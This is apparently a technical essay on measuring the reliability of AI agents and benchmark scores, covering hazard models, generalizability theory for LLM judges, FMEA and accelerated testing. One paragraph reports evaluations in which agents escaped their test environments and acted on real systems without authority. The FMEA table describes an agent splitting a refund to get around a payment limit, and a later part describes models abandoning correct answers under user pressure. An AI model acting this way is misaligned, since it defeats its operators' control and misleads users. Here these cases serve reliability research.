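The series rule suggests a way to predict success on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different task lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same hazard for every minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

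$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This is what would happen if a task consisted of many small steps, all of them necessary, and the agent could not recover from mistakes.

The proposal fixes the ratio between horizons:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.322.$$

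For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough, given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much less well. On its original set of tasks, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, the model would have succeeded on 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%.

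Later data also suggest that one constant hazard for all tasks is too simple. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted curves to METR's public records. For 19 of 20 models on METR's newer set of 228 tasks, the slopes imply an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The same holds for 17 of 32 models on the original set, where GPT-5 came closer to Ord's prediction, with a ratio of about 0.29. These figures are point estimates.

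At high success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, extrapolating from the 50% horizon with a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extrapolating with the curve that METR uses, drawn through both of the model's published horizons, gives about seven seconds.

### Differences between tasks

A low ratio may mean that an agent's hazard falls as it works through a task, or that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord's 2025 paper mentioned the second explanation in a footnote. According to Zhao, Ord concluded in February 2026 that the hazard falls, after other researchers had fitted more flexible curves.

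Suppose an agent almost never fails on the easy half of its tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the hard half. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds at nearly all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it still succeeds at nearly all of the easy ones but almost none of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Both overall rates match the figures for Opus 4.5, even though every task in the example has a constant hazard. The average hazard falls with task length only because the remaining successes come increasingly from easy tasks.

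Zhao proves that this is always possible when the 80% horizon on a METR-type curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Hazards that rise within each task can also produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from the curve alone whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

Repeated runs can help. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, two independent runs both succeed with probability

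$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2 = e^{-\lambda(2t)},$$

which is the single-run success rate at twice the length. If the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, this also holds for the average over all tasks. In the example, both runs succeed on 68% of 27-minute tasks, and a single run succeeds on 68% of 54-minute tasks. If the hazard rises within tasks, the matching length is less than double, and if it falls, more than double.

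Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five leading models on the original tasks, runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard. On the newer tasks, the same was true of three of the five models with enough data. The result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only the newer tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

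The test assumes that runs in different batches are independent, and the data cannot confirm this. It also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder for agents than human completion times indicate, the hazard will appear to rise even if mistakes do not build up. Testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each, would help separate these explanations.

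### What to record at each handoff

Multiplying component scores can give the wrong overall success rate, even for two steps. Suppose 80% of refund requests are clear and 20% are vague. A lookup agent finds the right order for all the clear requests and 75% of the vague ones, which is 95% overall. Given the right order, a second agent pays the correct refund for 99% of clear requests and 90% of vague ones. Its developers tested it on equal numbers of clear and vague requests, so its score is 94.5%.

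Multiplying the scores gives 90%, but the pipeline succeeds on $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 = 93\%$ of requests. More importantly, the product doesn't show that the pipeline fails on 1% of clear requests and 32.5% of vague ones. If the lookup agent records its confidence in each order, and that confidence is lower for vague requests, the company can send those requests to a person.

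For uncertainty to survive a handoff, the record has to include more than the chosen answer:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Original request and evidence, or links to them | Lets the next agent check the source instead of relying on a summary |
| Possible answers with their probabilities, and the event each probability refers to | Carries the uncertainty into the next decision |
| Model version, prompt, documents and tools | Reveals causes that several components share |
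| Time and result of every check, error and retry | Shows how often the pipeline recovers and which errors trigger others |
| One run number for all components, with the final outcome | Allows analysts to count joint failures and each step's success after earlier successes |

The run number is easy to overlook. If the lookup log records 5 failures in 100 runs and the refund log records 10, the total number of failed runs could be from 10 to 15, and finding the exact total requires matching the records by run number. The probabilities also need checking, because an agent's stated confidence, or an estimate from its trajectory, can be badly calibrated on the cases that reach the next step.

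Running the whole pipeline remains the most direct test, but establishing a high success rate takes many runs. Even if 100 independent runs all succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound is only 97%. Matched records can also show which component to improve, which the number of successful runs cannot.

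## Reliability of the test score itself

Running a whole pipeline many times yields a success rate, but the benchmark that produces this number is an instrument with its own uncertainty. If an agent completes 80% of 200 independent tasks, the standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points, which gives 80% ± 5.7 points with a coverage factor of 2. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

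### What the standard error leaves out

The 2.8 points describe how much the score would vary if the team drew 200 new tasks from the same pool, ran each once and kept everything else the same. With one run per task, this figure already includes the randomness of individual runs. The formula gives too small a standard error when a team runs each task several times and counts every run as a new task. Suppose the team runs each of the 200 tasks five times, and two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.6. Treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the correct figure is 2.3. A LessWrong post, *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, describes this mistake for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where treating all 52,104 trials as independent makes the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be.

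Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each agent, two agents' single-pass scores can differ by 4 points through chance alone, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

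Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If the 200 tasks come from 40 software projects with five tasks each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.8 points.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce error from a cause that affects most results together, such as a lenient judge, an unusual prompt or a poor harness. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) therefore proposes that every benchmark entry include a card describing the harness, along with a breakdown of how much score variation comes from it.

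### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers had the same problem with examinations. Suppose 20 students each write five essays and three examiners mark all of them. The marks differ because the students differ, some questions are harder, some examiners are stricter, and some examiners like a particular student's style. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues published generalizability theory, a general method for separating these causes.

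The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which here is the student. The conditions that could have been different, such as the questions and examiners, are called facets. The analyst then estimates a variance component for each source of variation, including the interactions between sources. For example, an examiner who takes five marks off students who write long sentences can change the ranking of the students, and this effect is a student-by-examiner interaction. Taking five marks off every student would leave the ranking unchanged.

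Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the method to benchmarks that language models grade. The object is the system $s$, and the facets are the item $i$ (a task or question), the judge $j$ and the run $r$:

$$Y_{sijr} = \mu + \alpha_s + \alpha_i + \alpha_{si} + \alpha_j + \alpha_{sj} + \alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{sij} + \varepsilon_{sijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_s$ is how far the system lies above or below it, $\alpha_{si}$ is the system's particular advantage or disadvantage on one item, and $\alpha_{sj}$ is one judge's particular bias for or against the system. The last term of the equation changes when the same judge scores the same answer again. For an agent, a run should also include a new attempt at the task, because attempts vary.

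When two systems face the same items and judges, $\alpha_i$, $\alpha_j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ are the same for both and cancel out of the comparison. What remains is the relative error variance for $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs:

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}.$$

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

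$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and psychologists conventionally want at least 0.8.

The coefficient applies to rankings. When a score is compared with a fixed limit, such as "at least 80%", the items' difficulty and the judges' strictness also count as error. Differences in strictness can be large. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk. The object was the transcript and the facet was the model. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% from everything else.

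With those average shares, a single model has a coefficient of $34.4/(34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52$ for rankings and 0.34 for score levels. Averaging seven models raises these to 0.88 and 0.79. On individual measures, the coefficient for the seven-model average reached 0.8 for rankings on ten of the 13 measures, but for score levels on only five.

Estimating a variance component requires data in which that facet varies. If one judge scores everything, the scores can't separate a system's quality from that judge's bias for or against it. A pilot study therefore has several judges score the same answers from several systems. If, averaged over many items, judge A scores system 1 six points above system 2 and judge B scores it two points below, that disagreement is evidence of system-by-judge variance.

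The prompt can be a facet too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample from the wider range people use, and concludes that the choice of prompt contributed little of the variance in its data. That result covers only those prompts and tasks, so a team using different prompts or tasks needs its own pilot.

### Sizing the next test

A decision study uses the components from a pilot to predict the error of a test that nobody has run yet. The useful output for comparing two systems is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between their scores that is significant at the 5% level:

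$$\mathrm{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

The 2 is there because both scores have errors.

Suppose judges score customer-service agents from 0 to 100. A pilot finds a system-by-item variance of 400 and a system-by-judge variance of 9, and the team ignores the smaller terms.

| Items | Judges | Relative error variance | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10.0 points |
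| 300 | 1 | 1.3 + 9 = 10.3 | 8.9 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7.3 points |

The item variance is more than 40 times the judge variance, but averaging over 100 items reduces it to 4, below the 9 that comes from using a single judge. Adding two judges would therefore reduce the error variance more than adding any number of items. It may also be cheaper, because the new judges can score the transcripts the team already has, whereas each new item requires running every agent again.

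The term "minimum detectable" slightly overstates the test's sensitivity. If the true difference were exactly 10 points, the test with 100 items and one judge would show a significant difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference would need to be about 14 points. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this kind of power calculation before a test to decide how many runs it needs.

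The coefficient for the same test depends on how much the agents differ. With 100 items and one judge, it is 0.73 if the agents are quite different (a system variance of 36) and 0.24 if they are close competitors (a system variance of 4). The minimum detectable difference is 10 points in both cases, as long as the error components stay the same. A team that wants to know whether a four-point gain is real needs the minimum detectable difference, not the coefficient.

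### How much judges add

Anand measured these components using about 350,000 judgements. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three sets of open-ended requests to chatbots, and from a fourth set of items chosen because systems scored differently on them. Most of the analysis covers 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

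Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a duplicate of another judge, which Anand accessed through a different provider. The table gives results with all nine judges and with only the six current ones. The ceiling is the coefficient a single judge would reach with unlimited items, $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2)$.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge data | Judges needed for 0.8, six-judge data |
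|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Selected items | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items, each scored three times. The same benchmark can need five judges or 25 depending on which judges the tester would consider using, so a reliability figure means little unless the report names those judges. Anand says a single current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, however many items are used. The estimated ceiling is 0.798, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above 0.8.

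With 30 items, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. Resampling only the items gives an interval that is too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 because it leaves out the variation between judges.

Running the same model through another provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as using a different model, so a panel of copies of one model would provide almost no more information than a single copy. Software can also hide variation between runs by returning stored replies. At first, this happened with 99.8% of Anand's repeated requests, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

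The scoring method mattered more than the number of judges. MT-Bench has its own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for some questions. Using these instead of the general 0-to-5 instructions raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the ceiling further, to 0.986, in a smaller experiment where four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 items. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Always putting the system's answer before the baseline's cancels the average advantage in comparisons between systems. But the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so testers need to use both orders.

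Even with both orders, one judge scoring 500 items could detect only differences in win rate of about 10 points or more. Most of this limit comes from the judge, because the study's system-by-judge variance of 0.0011 would still give a limit of 9.2 points with unlimited items. Anand instead attributes the limit to the number of items. The ceiling of 0.986 is so high because the systems were very unequal, with win rates from 10% to 87%.

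Anand also collected improvements that published papers had claimed. The median of 53 claimed gains in win rate was 7 points, and 37 of them were below the detectable difference for one judge. The median of 17 claimed gains on MT-Bench was 0.17 points, and all of them were below the threshold of 0.54 for the full 80 items. This is good evidence that many claims rest on too little data, but it doesn't show that the gains were false. The thresholds come from comparing many unrelated systems, while papers often compare two versions of one model. A judge's preference for that model's style may benefit both versions equally, in which case the real threshold would be lower.

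Scores from human judges also vary with the judge. On a set of machine-written summaries, the judge-related variance relative to the real differences between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for language-model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. These figures cover only one quality of the summaries on one old task, and they may make the language models look more reliable than they are.

Judging an agent is harder than judging a short answer. On data-analysis work, *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) compares judges that read an agent's whole record with judges that read only its final response. For judges that read the whole record, the average standard deviation of repeated scores for the same case rose from 0.23 on the simplest type of analysis to 0.41 on the most complex. For judges that read only the response, it rose from 0.18 to 0.24.

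Averaging over a large panel can make a score repeatable without making it useful. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), individual judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.003 from one run to the next, while the average of 32 judges moved by only 0.03. The average of 32 random numbers would also be fairly stable. The panel's average is informative only if real differences between the systems are larger than its remaining error.

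### Ranking models or ranking complete systems

Like the judge, the harness can affect a comparison between models. Suppose model A completes 70% of tasks with harness X and 60% with harness Y, while model B completes 60% with X and 70% with Y. After thousands of tasks, a company can be sure that A is the better choice with X. But both models average 65% across the two harnesses, and running more tasks won't make either one better overall.

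Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed both kinds of comparison in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their main data are 29,923 task attempts on nine benchmarks from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that runs many agents through shared software. The attempts cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Each result is a pass or a fail, so they fitted the variance components on the log-odds scale.

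If the object is the model $m$ and each model runs with $n_h$ harnesses, the coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{im}^2/n_i + \sigma_{mh}^2/n_h + \sigma_e^2/(n_i n_h)}.$$

The term $\sigma_{mh}^2/n_h$ doesn't depend on the number of tasks, just as $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$ doesn't in Anand's formula. If the object of measurement is instead the model together with its harness, differences between harnesses become part of what the test is meant to measure.

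Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the model coefficients by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, the model coefficient would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose between products even when it is a poor guide to which model is more capable.

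The values for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and on some benchmarks few models ran with more than one. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran with both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. The lowest estimate was 0.15, for Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The general point about tasks and harnesses follows from the formula, but the figure for a particular benchmark could change a lot with better data.

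Spreading a fixed number of tasks over the nine benchmarks raised the predicted coefficient for ranking models on many kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75. Running the full set costs more than \$47,000, while about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost \$8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71. The model ratings from the pooled analysis also agreed better with four other agent benchmarks than plain average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46, though three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models. A broad mix is less useful to a company that needs an agent for refunds and doesn't care how well the agent writes scientific code.

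The high coefficients for complete systems come from averaging over many tasks, and a result on a single task is much less reliable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran agent configurations repeatedly on individual tasks. On a task about estimating galaxy redshifts, differences between configurations made up only 33% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from variation between runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise that share to 71%.

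On a second task, which used astronomy questions, the share was 29% over all runs but only 7% among runs where the agent made a genuine attempt. Much of the apparent difference in skill therefore came from how often the agent made such an attempt.

Anand and Hardy et al. agree that adding test items soon stops helping if the test has only one or two judges or harnesses. *Are Tabular Foundation Model Rankings Reliable?* fits this pattern for models that predict from tables of data. Only two of its 14 datasets had a coefficient above 0.8, yet removing 80% to 99% of the items left the rankings nearly unchanged.

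The two studies measured different objects, however. Each of Anand's systems combines a model with a prompt and answers a question in text, and the error comes from judges. Hardy and colleagues studied models or complete agents, and their analysis has no term for judges. An agent test graded by a language model has both sources of error, and neither study shows their combined size. A team piloting such a test needs at least two harnesses and two judges to compare models. To compare finished products, it can leave each product in its own harness and vary only the judges.

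### Why KR-20 cannot describe a judge

Some evaluators want a reliability figure from the verdicts they already have, without a second judge or an answer key. One candidate is KR-20, a formula that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937 for examinations with right-or-wrong questions. For $K$ questions,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of people who get question $j$ right and $s^2$ is the variance of their total scores. The value is high if people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others.

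With a language-model judge, answers take the place of people and checklist items take the place of questions. KR-20 sums over answers and checklist items, but none of its terms vary by judge. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake throughout an answer, KR-20 counts the mistake as a real difference between answers.

KR-20 does not measure a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge ignores the content of answers and passes all ten items on a checklist for every long answer and none for every short one. If half the answers are long, KR-20 is exactly 1. If a separate coin flip instead decides whether each answer contains each item, KR-20 is about 0 even when the judge marks every item correctly.

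Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this on 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions, each with a ten-item checklist. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the checklist items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so KR-20 doesn't measure the judge's reliability here.

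The close match was partly luck. If the same number of mistakes had been spread at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. The actual mistakes were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which pushed KR-20 back up. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu describes two other statistics that people could mistake for a judge's accuracy in deciding whether an answer passes. The dependability index, $\Phi(\lambda)$, is the average squared distance of the answers' underlying scores from the pass mark $\lambda$, divided by the average squared distance of their observed scores from it. This ratio doesn't give the chance of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates the chance that an answer's result matches the result it would deserve on a much longer checklist, of which the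 ten items are a sample.

| Pass mark, items out of 10 | Judge's actual accuracy | $\Phi(\lambda)$, judge | $\Phi(\lambda)$, perfect judge | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

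A perfect judge has an accuracy of 1 by definition, but neither statistic is close to 1. At pass marks of 4 and 5, both are higher for the real judge than for the perfect one. All three statistics are still useful. KR-20 shows whether the checklist items rank answers consistently, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy shows whether an answer that passes would also pass on a different sample of items.

An evaluator needs correct labels, or a test that varies the judge's instructions, to learn about the judge. With labels, the simplest approach is to report two error rates, as *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) also recommends for judges that return yes or no. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present. If a judge had the same rates on whole tasks, an agent that completed 80% of them would score 82%, and one that completed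 40% would score 46%. The judge would therefore raise weak agents' scores most and understate the gap between the two agents.

Zhu's experiment used one judge and artificial answers, and its intervals are based on 13 questions. Counting the 30 unusable replies as mistakes lowers the judge's accuracy at a pass mark of 5 from 0.93 to 0.80. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on these figures because it follows from the formula.

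### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a score's reliability from its validity, which is whether the score reflects what people use it to show. The paper's main example is software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime. Developers usually train this software on records of who was arrested again. Police arrest some racial groups more often for crimes that all groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

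The same thing can happen when evaluating the customer-service agent. If the judges reward polite replies but the company wants correct refunds, adding judges and tasks will only measure politeness more precisely. Generalizability theory can't detect this if every judge shares the preference. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* makes the same point about a judge's systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

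Anand measured the gap on the machine-written summaries, which had expert ratings. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the largest test. The judges picked the experts' top three systems 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance, and larger tests did not improve this rate.

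Repeated answers from a model can mislead in the same way. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models a fixed table of gene data and asked them to choose the most important genes, a task with a statistical reference answer. It reports stability and correctness separately because a model can return the same genes every time and still disagree with the reference.

A more repeatable judge can be less valid. A judge that reads only the agent's final message gives steadier scores than one that reads the whole record, but it can't detect that the agent skipped the identity check. If that check matters, the company should have judges read the whole record and use more of them to reduce the extra noise.

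One way to test validity is to see whether scores predict results elsewhere. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a competition in which agents' rankings on public and private tasks had a correlation of −0.13, so the public ranking did not predict the private one. The public tasks may have measured the wrong skill, or the agents may have been so close in ability that they changed places at random. If the organisers knew the minimum detectable difference for each set of tasks, they could check whether the gaps between agents were large enough to rank them.

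## Failure records, accelerated tests and reliability growth

A benchmark score, however repeatable, covers only tasks chosen in advance. To find out how often a system fails in real use and whether repairs help, engineers need a record of its failures and of how much people used it. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues set out a programme for this, based on methods that reliability engineers use for machinery and software. A team defines failure and its severity, states the conditions its claim covers, and analyses how the system could fail. It then tests the system, monitors it in use, corrects faults, and compares failure rates before and after each correction.

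### Defining failure, severity and conditions

Pan and colleagues count unacceptable procedures as failures, as well as wrong results. If a company's office agent issues a refund without a required identity check, they count that as a failure even if the right customer gets the money. If the agent lacks information and passes the request to a person, they count that as a success. An agent that passed every request to a person would therefore never fail, so the company also needs to report how many requests the agent completes itself.

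They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This criterion is harder to apply because someone has to judge the reasoning, and the judge's mistakes enter the failure count. A language model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Skipped identity checks are much easier to count, because the company's database records whether each check happened.

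The programme multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, much like the safety score described earlier. Suppose 1% of requests end in a violation, and that 99% of violations cost the company \$20 each and 1% cost \$10,000 each. The average violation costs about \$120, so the expected loss is \$1.20 per request, and more than 80% of it comes from the \$10,000 violations. A test of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including one of these. If it includes none, the estimated loss would be only around 20 cents per request, so a team has to look for severe failures deliberately.

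The operational envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the team makes its claim. For the refund agent, it might cover only orders under \$500. The team should also state whether it includes customers who try to trick the agent. A narrow envelope makes high reliability easier to claim, but if 30% of real requests fall outside it, the claim doesn't cover them. The company should therefore measure that share too.

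### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that engineers fill in before anything goes wrong. For each part or step, they list how it could fail, the likely cause, the effects, how someone would notice, and what would prevent the failure or limit the damage. Pan and colleagues sort the failures of AI systems into four levels, which the table applies to the refund agent.

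| Level | Failure | Cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Refuses a valid refund | Search tool returns last year's policy | Old date on the policy | Check the date before using a document |
| Operational loop | Pays one refund twice | Payment tool times out and the agent tries again | Two payments for one order | Look up the payment before any retry |
| Agentic conduct | Pays \$300 in two parts despite a \$200 limit | The limit applies to each payment, not each order | Several payments to one customer | Separate program that enforces a limit per order |
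| Network and governance | Reviewing agent approves a refund to the wrong customer | Reviewer receives only a summary | Reviewer never opens the order | Give the reviewer the original record |

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. The operational loop has failed if the agent didn't carry out its checks and follow its stopping rules, whereas the agent's conduct has failed if an action went beyond what the company authorised.

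One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 in which agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. The agents found a network path out, kept going past the intended boundary, and acted on systems they had no authority to touch, while the people running the evaluations supervised them too weakly. Two analysts could file such an incident under different levels, so a company that counts failures by level needs a rule for these cases and a check that its analysts apply it consistently.

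In traditional FMEA, engineers often rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. The product helps engineers prioritize repairs, but it isn't a measurement of risk, because a rating of 10 need not mean twice as much as a rating of 5. The FMEA table also includes only failures that somebody thought of, and one reason to test is to find others.

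### Accelerated tests

Some failures are too rare to find by testing under normal conditions. An accelerated test applies extra stress so that they happen sooner, and the engineer then works out what the results imply for normal use. If $t_s$ is the time to failure under stress and $t_0$ the time in normal use, then

$$t_0 = A_F\,t_s,$$

where $A_F$ is the acceleration factor. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, give the standard example of heat, for which engineers use the Arrhenius model of chemical reactions. With temperatures in kelvin, the model gives

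$$A_F = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_0} - \frac{1}{T_s}\right)\right].$$

Here $k$ is the Boltzmann constant and $E_a$ is the activation energy, which depends on the chemical process that causes the failure. If a component runs at 55 °C in normal use and at 125 °C in the test, an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts gives a factor of 78, so 1,000 hours of testing represent about nine years of use. With 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is 22 and the same test represents two and a half years. An engineer who assumes the wrong failure process can therefore badly misjudge the component's life.

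Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate tests of AI systems. Engineers can run more tasks per hour, supply harder inputs such as deliberate attacks, or make the operating conditions worse, for instance with bad weather or faulty tools. Running more tasks per hour is the easiest to relate to normal use, but it misses faults that depend on elapsed time, such as a password expiring after 30 days.

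Stresses can also interact, and four stresses at ten levels each give 10,000 combinations. In a Latin hypercube design, ten tests cover every level of every stress exactly once, and engineers can choose tests that lie far apart. This covers the range with few tests but can miss a failure that occurs only under one particular combination.

Neural networks have no equivalent of the Arrhenius model. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that accelerated testing requires knowing precisely why a system fails, and that vision networks probably have many interacting failure mechanisms. For example, tests on well-lit photographs of animals do not show how a network performs in the dark. The paper concludes that methods from hardware engineering cannot provide strong evidence that such a network is safe.

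This is a good argument against deriving a total failure rate from stress tests. It is weaker for a single cause when the team knows how often that cause occurs. Suppose the payment tool times out in one request in 1,000 in normal use. A test forces a timeout in each of 1,000 requests, and the agent pays twice in 40 of them. Double payments after timeouts should affect $0.04 \times 0.001$ of requests, or one in 25,000. It would take about a million requests in normal use to produce the same 40 failures.

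The calculation assumes that the artificial timeouts resemble real ones. A real outage might last an hour and disable the lookup that prevents double payments. Deliberate attacks may have no stable frequency to multiply by, because attackers can do more of whatever works. The fault injection results described earlier have the same limitation.

### How long a correct answer lasts under pressure

Survival analysis deals with the time until an event, including cases where the event has not yet happened when observation stops. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to conversations in which a user keeps challenging a correct answer. The benchmark had 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. Each question came with up to eight follow-ups of different kinds, such as an emotional appeal or a claim that experts disagree. The analysis covered 36,951 turns from nine language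 models and included only conversations in which the first answer was correct.

The event is the first wrong answer. If $h(u)$ is the probability that a model gives its first wrong answer at turn $u$, having been right until then, the probability that it is still right after turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr).$$

With a hazard of 10% at every turn, 43% of conversations would last all eight turns without a wrong answer. Analysts call these conversations censored, because the first wrong answer might have come after turn eight or never. Leaving them out would underestimate the models' reliability, while assuming they would never have failed would overestimate it.

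Li and colleagues measured how much the meaning of the user's message changed from one turn to the next. Large changes were associated with a much higher hazard, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. However, each follow-up came from one of eight templates, so the size of the change partly identifies the type of challenge, and the type of challenge may explain the higher hazard.

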